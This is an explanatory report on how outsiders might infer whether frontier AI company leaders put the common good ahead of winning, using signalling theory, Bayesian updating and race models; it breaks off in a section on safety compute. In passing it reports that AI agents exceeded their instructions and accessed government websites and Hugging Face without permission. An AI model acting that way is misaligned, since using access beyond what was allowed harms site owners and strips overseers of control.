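# Measuring whether AI company leaders put the common good ahead of winning

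## What is being measured, and why outsiders cannot see it directly

A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Several of their leaders have warned that the technology could do catastrophic harm, and say they are building it for everyone's benefit. They are also competing with one another for customers, researchers, chips and the technical lead. When benefiting everyone conflicts with winning, somebody has to choose, and how that person weighs the two matters to the rest of the world. Outsiders can only infer this from what the company does, and almost anything a company does has more than one explanation.

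On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI said it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

At least four kinds of leader would have made the same decision. One puts the public first and delays because the model might hurt people. Another fears lawsuits, because OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. A third wants publicity, and the timing was very good for that, with AI executives due to meet President Trump the next day and OpenAI's developer conference on the same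 date. A fourth has a product that is not ready, and delays because businesses will not pay for an agent that does not follow its instructions. Everything in Beaumont's report is compatible with all four. Economists call this observational equivalence: leaders with different motives would behave in the same way, so an observer cannot infer the motive from the behaviour.

Because outsiders can't see leaders' motives directly, commentators tend to infer them from what they already believe. When Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to a few selected parties, the AI critic Gary Marcus described the move in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as part of a publicity routine of "scare, hype, release" that he traced back to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* drew the same comparison but allowed that the caution might be justified. The resemblance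 between the two launches can't show whether the companies were sincere, because sincerely worried companies would have acted the same way.

The four leaders would act differently in other circumstances. If the company had legal immunity, the leader who fears lawsuits would no longer have a reason to wait. The one who wants publicity would gain nothing from a delay that nobody heard about. The one with the unfinished product would release it as soon as customers were satisfied, even if it still endangered other people. To learn anything about motives, an outsider has to find circumstances like these, where one kind of leader would accept a loss that another would refuse.

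### The terms

*Orientation* is how much weight a leader gives to everyone's outcome relative to the company's chance of winning. *Winning* means being first to develop the most capable AI, or dominant in it, with the profit and power that brings. A *frontier company* develops AI models at or near the highest capability available.

Nobody can observe orientation, so estimating it requires an *indicator*, something observable that serves as evidence of it. A delayed release or the share of staff working on safety could be one. *Construct validity* is the degree to which an indicator measures what it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where a test of intelligence may turn out to measure schooling. Similarly, the length of a safety report might reflect a leader's concern for the public or the size of the legal department. The same problem arises in measuring AI itself.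 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites work on construct validity when it calls assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often off target.

### Motives, beliefs, freedom and practice

Orientation here means what a leader wants. People arguing about AI leaders often confuse it with how dangerous the leader thinks the technology is, how much room competition leaves the leader to act, and how good the company's safety work is.

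Leaders' beliefs about risk can easily hide their motives, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a delay would lower a company's chance of being first by eight percentage points. Anna would give up ten points of that chance to remove one point of catastrophic risk, and she thinks the delay would remove one point. The delay is worth ten points to her, so she delays. Ben is more selfish and would give up only two points for each point of risk, but he thinks the delay would remove five. It is also worth ten points to him, so he delays too. Clara cares exactly as much as Anna but thinks the delay would remove only half a point. It is worth five points to her, so she releases the model. An outsider who ranked the three by their conduct would put Ben above Clara, although she gives reducing risk five times as much weight relative to winning as he does. Each decision depends on that weight multiplied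 by how much risk the leader thinks the delay would remove, so an outsider can't work out the weight from the decision alone.

Competition complicates this further, because a leader may want to slow down but expect that doing so would hand the lead to someone worse. The pressure also appears in the laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. A planned comparison of the two higher levels found no difference in how often people chose Unsafe, and the players' measured appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

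Players whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had nearly twice the odds of choosing it themselves. Falling behind seemed to push people the same way, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. These findings were exploratory; the researchers looked for them after their planned tests had failed. The risk also fell on the player who took it, so the experiment did not measure concern for other people. It does suggest that position in a race can affect behaviour in ways that personal attitudes don't predict.

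The quality of a company's safety practice is the easiest of the four to inspect, but it is poor evidence of the leader's motives, though outsiders often treat it as such. A purely self-interested leader may run excellent safety tests because customers want reliable products and courts punish carelessness. A public-spirited leader may run bad tests for lack of money or staff, or because nobody yet knows how to do better. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported a good example from September 2026. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, writing of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger also said he believed that Anthropic was trying its best, and that it had no plan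 yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Both statements can be true, because the first is about motives and the second is about practice.

### The leader who thinks winning is the common good

Some leaders do not see the common good and winning as separate things to trade against each other, although this section has treated them that way so far. These leaders are the hardest case for any measure.

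In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, illustrates AI company leaders' reasoning with a hypothetical person, Alice. She is considering an action that would be bad if judged only by its effects on other people, but that would raise her chance of beating her rival, Bob. She believes it is "better for the world" that she wins, so she concludes that the better odds outweigh the harm, and goes ahead. Her reasoning need not be mistaken or insincere. But wherever the argument applies, a leader wholly devoted to humanity and a leader wholly devoted to winning will do the same thing and give the same reasons.

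Real leaders make arguments like this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his a Race to the Top, in which a careful company pulls its competitors upward by example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that this works better when the company is in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He denies that the idea means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power because it believes in universal prosperity. As The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out, the principles also justify the company's business decisions, and Amodei's argument does the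 same for Anthropic. This is weak evidence against either man, because a leader who had chosen a strategy for the public's sake would also have a public-spirited justification for it.

The two kinds of leader could respond differently to a rival who is just as careful and further ahead. A leader for whom winning is only a means should be able to accept that rival's success. OpenAI once promised something close to this. Its 2018 charter, which ETO AGORA reproduces, committed it to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) before OpenAI did. The weak point is who decides whether a rival qualifies. Saunders doubts that people who have put years into building something can think critically about its dangers, and a leader who badly wants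 to win will find it easy to believe that nobody else is fit to. Even an honest answer about that belief would then mislead, because the belief came from the wish to win.

Saunders recommends that racers write down in advance when they would stop, check whether the race is as close as they assume, and seriously try alternatives to racing. A reluctant racer has good reason to do all this, but someone who just wants to win can also do it and choose stopping conditions that will never be met, so evaluators need to read the conditions.

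### Whose common good?

Even if outsiders could observe a leader's orientation directly, they would still need to define what counts as a good outcome for everyone, and people reasonably disagree about that.

Amodei began as a biologist and went into AI because he thought it would become the fastest route to new medical treatments. If he is right, delay means that some people die who could have been treated. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and anyone who accepts a figure like that will consider a few months' delay a small loss. Altman worries about power and wants general AI in as many hands as possible, so that a few companies do not control it. People disagree about how to achieve this. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei rejected as false the choice between regulation and distributing AI widely through open models, which anyone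 can download and run. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives priority to the nation, and said in remarks quoted by Axios that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead in AI. Rendall and colleagues think this view misjudges even the national interest, because a country that races may lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI it builds.

Any indicator has to favour some of these over others. One that credits a leader for a six-month delay ranks avoiding catastrophic risk above medical progress and national advantage. Publishing a model for anyone to download spreads power but also makes a dangerous model impossible to recall, so different scorers may count it for or against a leader. Taking a side may well be right, but a low score does not prove selfishness, because the leader may care about the public as much as the scorer does and disagree about what is good for it.

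### Are motives worth measuring?

Some people think measuring leaders' motives is a distraction. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that investors and suppliers of compute have great leverage over AI companies and need to justify enormous spending. It concludes that the pursuit of profit weakens the companies' special structures and internal safety rules, so outsiders should put less hope in them. If that is right, it hardly matters who is in charge. Olah (2026) makes a milder version of the argument from inside the industry. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, he told his audience at the Vatican that commercial pressure, geopolitics, pride and ambition will always influence the people at these companies, however sincere they are. He concluded that the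 world needs critics who stand outside those incentives. The practical advice that follows is to watch conduct and build institutions rather than try to judge leaders' character.

Past conduct and rules don't show how a leader would act in a new situation that nobody foresaw. Saunders recalls a discussion at OpenAI of a draft policy on dangerous capabilities that did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the "Critical" level, a danger to humanity as a whole. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether one couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. OpenAI then committed not to, and Saunders gives it credit for that. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the advisory group, so the chief executive's motives matter a great deal in such a case. Marcus makes the same point in *Sam Altman, unconstrained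 by the truth*, asking whether readers would want Altman alone to decide on the release of a future model that could enable a massive bioweapon.

The two camps differ mainly over how much discretion a leader has. If investors and rivals dictate every important choice, knowing the leader's motives does not help predict what the company will do. Some evidence suggests that they do not dictate every choice. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find that OpenAI and Anthropic both let self-appointed individuals override investors and decide how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit. These are formal powers, and investors may still get their way in practice. Character also matters when institutions constrain leaders, because people run those institutions. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit whose board had a duty to put humanity's safety above the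 company's success, according to the New Yorker article excerpted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. Saunders writes that this structure failed in the board crisis of November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

So leaders' motives are worth some effort to assess, in proportion to how much freedom they have to decide. People who disagree about whether character matters can also agree on a remedy. Marcus, who distrusts Altman personally, wants outside review of his decisions, and someone who cared nothing for character would ask for the same thing.

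### Who needs an answer

Employees judge a leader's priorities when deciding whether to stay. Saunders left OpenAI after he stopped believing that its leadership was acting in good faith. His fears were confirmed by agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. For someone who joined to make AI safe, the leader's priorities determine whether the company will act on their work when it gets in the way of a launch.

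Governments have to decide how much they can leave to voluntary restraint. After OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed the decision but complained that without mandatory standards the public was "just trusting the AI giants" (post reproduced in lamplighter, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called the delay great news and said that outsiders need a way to determine how the company reached its decision. Even a legislator who trusted every current leader might want a statute, since leaders get replaced.

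Investors judge the same evidence the opposite way. Fried and Reiter describe people who put billions into a company and then depend on someone else's view of how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit. To these investors, a strongly public-spirited leader is a financial risk that the share price should reflect.

Rivals need to know whether a competitor would respond to their restraint by holding back too or by speeding up. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment answered Unsafe with Unsafe, and a chief executive who expects a competitor to act unsafely has the same reason to hurry. OpenAI could not have kept its 2018 promise to assist a value-aligned project without judging that project's orientation. Euronews (2026) found no mention of stepping aside in the principles Altman published in 2026.

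An AI company leader has reason to appear public-spirited to recruits and legislators but competitive to investors. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, says technology companies have long announced one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts against mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require.

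## What actions can reveal about motives: signalling and race models

A leader gives up almost nothing by announcing concern for humanity, whether or not the concern is real. Economists call such a statement *cheap talk*. A *costly signal* requires a sacrifice that a sender with other motives would be less willing to make. Lobbying against safety rules costs much more than praising them, so if a company does both, as Bores alleges, the lobbying is better evidence of what it wants.

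The line between cheap talk and a costly signal can be blurry. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Publishing a blog post is free, but a lawyer suing OpenAI could use this one against the company, so publishing it may have carried some risk. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The pause was clearly a sacrifice, but whether it shows concern for the public depends on whether leaders who cared only about winning would also have paused.

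### How a price separates senders

Signalling theory goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a degree raises lifetime pay by 100, and that able students would need at least 60 to make up for the effort of earning it, while less able students would need at least 140. Only the able students enrol, so employers can identify them by their degrees even if, as Spence assumed, the courses teach nothing useful. If the degree raised pay by 200 instead, the reward would outweigh the same effort for both kinds of student, so all of them would enrol and employers could no longer use the degree to tell them apart.

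A large sacrifice is therefore not enough to show good motives. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a credible signal has to require a sacrifice from a dishonest sender, but need not require one from an honest sender. An outsider needs to know both how much revenue a company gave up and whether a company with worse motives would have given up as much.

James Fearon brought the idea into the study of international relations in 1997, with two mechanisms that he called sinking costs and tying hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's distinction combines two questions, whether the sender's loss comes now or later and whether it depends on what the sender does afterwards. The combinations of answers give four mechanisms. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research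 centre at Georgetown University.

A company *ties its hands* when it makes a promise that it will be penalised for breaking. The brief's examples include public commitments to test AI models. Such a commitment risks embarrassment or worse only for a company that doesn't intend to run the tests. This works only if somebody can find out that the promise was broken and is willing to punish the company.

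The sender bears *sunk costs* at the start and can't recover them, whatever it does next. CSET gives the example of building large testing facilities. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. That decision carried a sunk cost because Anthropic can't recover the sales it missed in the meantime, even if it releases the model later.

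*Instalment costs* fall due in the future regardless of how others respond. For example, an AI company might install accounting tools that track how its data centres use their chips, and then have to pay to keep them running. The signal is only as credible as others' expectation that the company will keep paying. Quek observes that a sender who could stop paying may also need to tie its hands to be believed.

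The sender bears *reducible costs* up front but can recover them by following through. As an example, CSET suggests investment in more interpretable models, whose internal workings people can understand. A developer benefits from that investment if it later deploys AI carefully, but wastes much of it if it abandons caution. Such investment is rather weak evidence of orientation, because interpretable models may also sell better.

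Real acts usually combine these types of signal. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, which has a sunk cost for construction and then instalments for maintenance. Similarly, a company that opens its models to outside testers could pay for the facilities, owe salaries for years and face embarrassment if it removed the testers.

Quek also tested how people respond to each kind of cost, in four online experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. They also read that the cost of the threat to X had been, or would be, 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

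| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | Now | None | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | Later | None | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers the cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small costs added nothing to credibility unless they were reducible, meaning the sender could recover them. Quek borrows Fearon's explanation that a half-hearted signal shows the sender was unwilling to send a bigger one. Large costs increased credibility for tied hands, sunk costs and reducible costs. For instalments, the difference between the highest cost and no cost was not statistically significant.

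The comparison between types is somewhat suspect, because X made the same free threat in all four zero-cost conditions and only the wording differed, yet the average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the whole effect of a high sunk cost. The experiments also measured whether people believed a threat, not whether they were right to. In Quek's earlier games, which were played for money, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it.

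### Why an honest leader may not send the signal

All of these experiments were about threats. Yoder compares coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to show that it will fight, with reassurance, in which it tries to show that its goals are compatible with the other side's. He argues that reassurance is systematically harder, and an AI leader who wants to look public-spirited has to do something closer to reassurance.

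A government that intends to fight can show this by saying so in public. Voters would punish it for backing down, but that is a risk only for a government that is bluffing. A government that wants to show it is peaceful mostly has no equivalent signal. Scholars have suggested that it could cut its forces, pass up easy expansion, sign arms control agreements, or buy defensive weapons even where offensive ones work better. Nearly all of these steps would leave it more exposed to third countries, which a peaceful government also wants to avoid. It may therefore send no signal, or only a weak one that an aggressive government could copy without giving up much.

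Companies are not states, but they face much the same obstacle. A leader who delays a model to reassure the public gives time to rivals who have reassured nobody. If the leader believes those rivals are reckless, the delay may seem worse to them than to someone who only wanted the money. Failing to make a large gesture to reassure the public is therefore poor evidence of selfishness.

Tying hands is also harder in reassurance, because it works only if the audience cares enough to punish a broken promise. Domestic publics tend to punish leaders more for concessions than for toughness, and Yoder cites experiments in which leaders lost less support for breaking an assurance than for breaking a threat, or lost none at all. Shareholders may be a similar audience for an AI company, since few would punish a chief executive for abandoning a promise to slow down. Employees or courts might, so it matters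 to whom the company made the promise and what they can do if the company breaks it.

Yoder's point about growing power may be the most worrying one for AI. A rising state cooperates while it is weak because stronger states could stop its rise, so an aggressive state has good reason to act like a peaceful one until it no longer needs to. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell from China's cooperation what it would do later, because China would have cooperated whether its aims were peaceful or aggressive. An AI company that still needs regulators' goodwill, outside capital and idealistic recruits is in much the same position. Its good behaviour now is weak evidence of what its leader would do with a decisive technical lead, when the leader's orientation would matter most.

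Cooperative states can also look selfish. In the late nineteenth century the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain supported an open world economy, and Britain could not easily tell whether the Americans opposed that economy or were just letting others support it. A careful AI company might similarly leave expensive safety research to a richer competitor that shares its results. Finally, an outsider may not know which issue an act concerns, so a company could accept strict rules on a subject it cares little about and present this as general goodwill.

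### A threshold for one cautious step

A small model makes it clearer what a single act can show. It is an illustration, not an estimate of anybody's motives. A leader is considering a cautious step, such as delaying a release. The step has a private cost *c*, in lost sales and a smaller lead, and a reputational return *r*, in goodwill from recruits, customers and regulators. The leader believes it would bring the public a benefit *b*. Orientation is *w*: a leader with *w* = 0 ignores everyone else, and one with *w* = 1 values a unit of public benefit as much as a unit of the company's own. The leader takes the step if

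*r* − *c* + *w*·*b* ≥ 0.

When *b* is positive, taking the step therefore shows that

*w* ≥ (*c* − *r*)/*b*.

Let *c* be 100, *r* be 80 and *b* be 200. The step loses the company 20 on balance, so a leader who takes it must give the public a weight of at least 20/200, or 0.1, and one who declines must give it less. If *r* is 120 instead, the step makes a profit of 20, so even a leader with *w* = 0 would take it. An outsider who sees the step taken then learns nothing about *w*, as with Spence's degree when the pay premium is bigger.

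Outsiders rarely know these figures well. Even if they could estimate both *c* and *r* to within 10%, the cost could be anything from 90 to 110 and the return anything from 72 to 88. The net loss would then lie between 2 and 38, and the minimum for *w* between 0.01 and 0.19. Small errors in two large numbers can produce a large relative error in the difference between them. The reputational return is particularly hard to estimate because so many audiences contribute to it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics (2023)* treats companies, workers, governments, universities and think tanks as parts of one system, in which calls for accountability influence how companies behave.

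Knowing *c* and *r* exactly wouldn't solve the problem that Anna and Ben illustrated. Behaviour depends only on the product of *w* and *b*, so a leader who cares less but fears more can act the same as one who cares more. If Ben's estimate of *b* is five times Anna's in every decision and his weight is a fifth of hers, they will act alike however long an outsider watches. An outsider who plugs in their own estimate of the danger will get a precise figure for *w* that may be wrong by a factor of five. To separate *w* from *b*, the outsider needs independent evidence of what the leader believed, such as a forecast the leader wrote down at the time for some other purpose.

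Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that some physicists on the American atomic bomb project feared a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled deciding that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. He later set the acceptable risk at about three in a million, and the project continued when the calculated risk came out slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision pure fantasy and thinks a realistic estimate might have been about 1%. Someone who knew only that the work continued could not tell whether Compton cared little about the possible catastrophe or thought it very unlikely.

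The sign of *b* can also change, and *b* is normally negative for leaders who equate winning with the common good. Suppose a leader thinks a delay would spare the public harm worth 200 but would also help a worse rival to win, which would do harm worth 300, so *b* is −100. With a reputational return of 80, no leader with a positive weight on the public delays. If the return rises to 150, the condition becomes 50 − 100*w* ≥ 0, and only leaders with *w* of 0.5 or less delay. The most public-spirited leaders forgo the good publicity and don't delay, so an evaluator who awards points for delay would rank them last.

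Fear for one's own life can have the opposite effect, making a selfish leader look concerned for others. An AI catastrophe could kill the people who caused it, so a leader benefits personally from reducing the risk. Adding this private benefit to the model as *d* changes the condition to *r* + *d* − *c* + *w*·*b* ≥ 0. In the original example, a *d* of 20 is enough to make a leader with *w* = 0 delay the release. Preventing harms that fall only on other people, such as fraud against strangers or job losses in distant countries, is therefore better evidence of concern for others than taking precautions against extinction, even though extinction is far worse.

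### How far one act should move a belief

The threshold model treats a leader's decision as certain once the numbers are known. In practice, an outsider can only say that one kind of leader is more likely than another to act in a certain way. After the leader acts, the outsider can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that the leader has one motive rather than another. The new odds equal the old odds times the probability of the act under the first motive, divided by its probability under the second.

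Suppose an outsider thinks a company's leader is equally likely to be public-spirited or self-interested, and the company then delays a release. If a public-spirited leader would delay with probability 0.6 and a self-interested one with probability 0.4, the outsider's belief that the leader is public-spirited rises only from 50% to 60%. If the self-interested leader's probability were 0.1 instead, and the public-spirited leader's were still 0.6, that belief would rise to 86%. The delay is stronger evidence in the second case because a self-interested leader would rarely choose it.

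Two people who agree about everything the company did could still disagree about its leader's motives because they started with different views. On the stronger evidence, a sceptic who initially gave the public-spirited motive a 10% probability would move to only 40%, while an admirer who started at 90% would reach 98%.

The same arithmetic applies to Yoder's result. Suppose a signal requires so much sacrifice that even public-spirited leaders send it only 20% of the time, and self-interested ones 2% of the time. An outsider who starts at even odds would be 91% confident that a leader is public-spirited after seeing the signal. Not seeing it would lower that confidence only to 45%, because most leaders of both kinds don't send it. A scorecard that added a point for the signal and subtracted one for its absence would wrongly give the two observations equal weight.

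Acts by the same company are seldom independent, so counting each one as separate evidence can make weak signals look strong. Suppose a leader who puts the common good first has a 60% chance of taking a given act, and a leader who puts winning first has a 40% chance. Three independent acts of this kind would each multiply the odds by 1.5, raising belief that the leader puts the common good first from 50% to 77%. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it also published a 244-page document describing the model and gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences. These could be counted as three signs of caution, but they all followed from one decision about how to handle one model. Once a company has decided to withhold a model, either kind of leader has good reason to explain why and to let some partners use it. If the explanation and the partnerships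 each had a 90% chance under both motives, given the decision to withhold, they would add no evidence, and belief should stay at the 60% supported by the withholding alone.

The general rule is to ask how likely each new act was under each motive, *given the acts already seen*. Acts may share a cause that can be hard to spot. A lawsuit, an approaching stock market listing or a new communications director could produce a year of cautious gestures, and an outsider who counted each gesture as separate evidence would become far too confident.

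### What self-interested racers would do

Each of these calculations needs an estimate of how a self-interested leader would behave, and intuition is a bad guide to that. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AGI and finds that whether such a leader would neglect safety and oppose regulation, as many people assume, depends on the competition.

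Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so the industry moves faster and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Up to a critical number of competitors, firms can still expect to gain from achieving AGI. Beyond that number, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

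An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the model, shows how this can happen. Five purely self-interested firms compete for a prize worth 50, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe.

| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Firm's chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five race | 30% | 20% | 7 − 30 = −23 |
| The firm drops out and the others race | 30% | 0% | 0 − 30 = −30 |
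| The firm slows down alone | 28% | 10% | 3.6 − 28 = −24.4 |
| A common rule slows all five | 10% | 20% | 9 − 10 = −1 |

Every firm would be better off at zero, with no race at all. But while the others are racing, a firm does worse if it drops out or slows down alone. A rule that binds everyone is worth 22 to each firm. A purely selfish firm would therefore refuse to slow down by itself but would ask the government to slow everyone down. Self-interest is enough to explain both choices, without the hypocrisy a critic would see in them or the public spirit an admirer would see in the request. Bueno de Mesquita says that real calls for AI regulation, likewise, need not come only from public-minded restraint.

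In the first two rows the firm faces the same 30% risk whatever it does, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. Racing beats dropping out by 7 whether the loss is 100 or 1,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar cancellation in decisions about when to deploy AGI, and concludes that a bigger catastrophe does not deter the racers. But this holds only if the firm can't reduce the risk. Slowing down alone cuts the risk by two percentage points. With a loss of 1,000, that cut is worth 20, which is more than the firm gives up in expected winnings, so it now prefers to slow down, even though it still doesn't care about anyone else.

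*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when profit alone could produce this kind of restraint. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance while safety progresses at a fixed, slower pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever. Suppose safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, and profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race but 5% if both keep pace with safety. Racing forever then adds 5 percentage points to annual growth, so keeping pace is better for both firms if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 5% a year.

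Each firm might still do better by racing while the other holds back, so this comparison doesn't settle what they will do. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium (a pattern that neither firm gains by abandoning alone). When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so the same two firms, with the same motives and facing the same danger, might race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. Faster progress in safety research and more patience about profits both favour pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder, since a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

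### Safety effort can change while motives stay the same

These models give outsiders several reasons not to infer a change in motives from a change in safety effort. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a new competitor is enough to make an existing firm shift resources from safety to speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of doom below the critical market size and raises it above that size. A company may expand its safety work after a large investment because it has a bigger budget, even if its leader's priorities haven't changed.

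Leaders with different priorities may also behave alike, so an outsider who sees equally reckless companies cannot conclude that their leaders are equally reckless. In Polborn's model, players choose how much restraint to impose on a dangerous technology, and the least restrained player determines the risk to all. If someone else is already less careful, a player's extra restraint protects nobody and reduces their own chance of winning. All players therefore choose the same level of restraint in any pure-strategy equilibrium (one without randomised choices). Whether a level can last depends only on the player who values winning most. If a small technical advantage is decisive enough, all players abandon restraint completely, even if they all value winning far less than survival.

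Commitments can also be self-interested. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed can induce its competitors to slow down, which may leave all of them better off. A selfish leader might then be glad to make such a commitment. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about restraint by a single firm. In Gan's model, three labs race through the final stage of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. When only one lab slows to that pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and much of the benefit disappears. A leader who believed this model would have a public-spirited reason to refuse unilateral restraint.

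Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75%, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose the strength of competition that would make the labs race at the assumed speed. The calculation shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but it isn't evidence that competition is that strong.

A company that delays deploying AI may be acting in its own interest rather than making a sacrifice for the common good. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can push firms to deploy AI too early when moving first brings an advantage. It can also make them wait too long, because a firm that holds back can learn from its rivals' experiments for free.

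### What the models leave out

Race models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they do, but in Polborn's earlier model two players are the worst case, because a small loosening of restraint is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players. Its effect on a player's chance of winning is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players, which falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. Polborn's players give up nothing directly when they show restraint, while the firms in the later model have to divide their resources between safety and speed. Polborn worked on both models, so the opposite results come from their different assumptions. To predict how a selfish company would respond to a new rival, an outsider first has to choose between those assumptions.

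Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, list their simplifications unusually clearly. In the basic version of their game, two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to accelerate. The game assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI, and that both have the same information and the same view of the risks and benefits. The company models relax some of these assumptions but add other restrictions. Fudenberg and Koh fix the pace of safety progress, so firms cannot speed it up by spending more. In Gan's model, labs choose one research share and keep it throughout, and their payoffs exclude harm to people outside the labs.

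The assumption of shared beliefs is the most serious of these for measuring orientation. Leaders disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, which makes *w* hard to separate from *b*, and a model that gives everyone the same beliefs leaves this problem out. The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker with a known payoff. In a real company, a chief executive may delay over investors' objections, or a board may insist on a delay that the chief executive opposes, and outsiders would see the same delay in both cases.

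## Safety budgets, staff and computing power

A chip running a safety experiment can't train a stronger model or serve a paying customer at the same time. Frontier companies usually want more chips than they have, so giving compute to safety appears to mean giving up some of that other work, and the amount given might help outsiders infer a leader's priorities. Compute use also leaves records. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (R&D). But companies have published very few figures on their safety compute, and those few measure different things.

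### Two percentages from 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026) proposes three measurements, one of which is how a company divides its compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the result for Anthropic, where safety work took about 6% of AI R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July.

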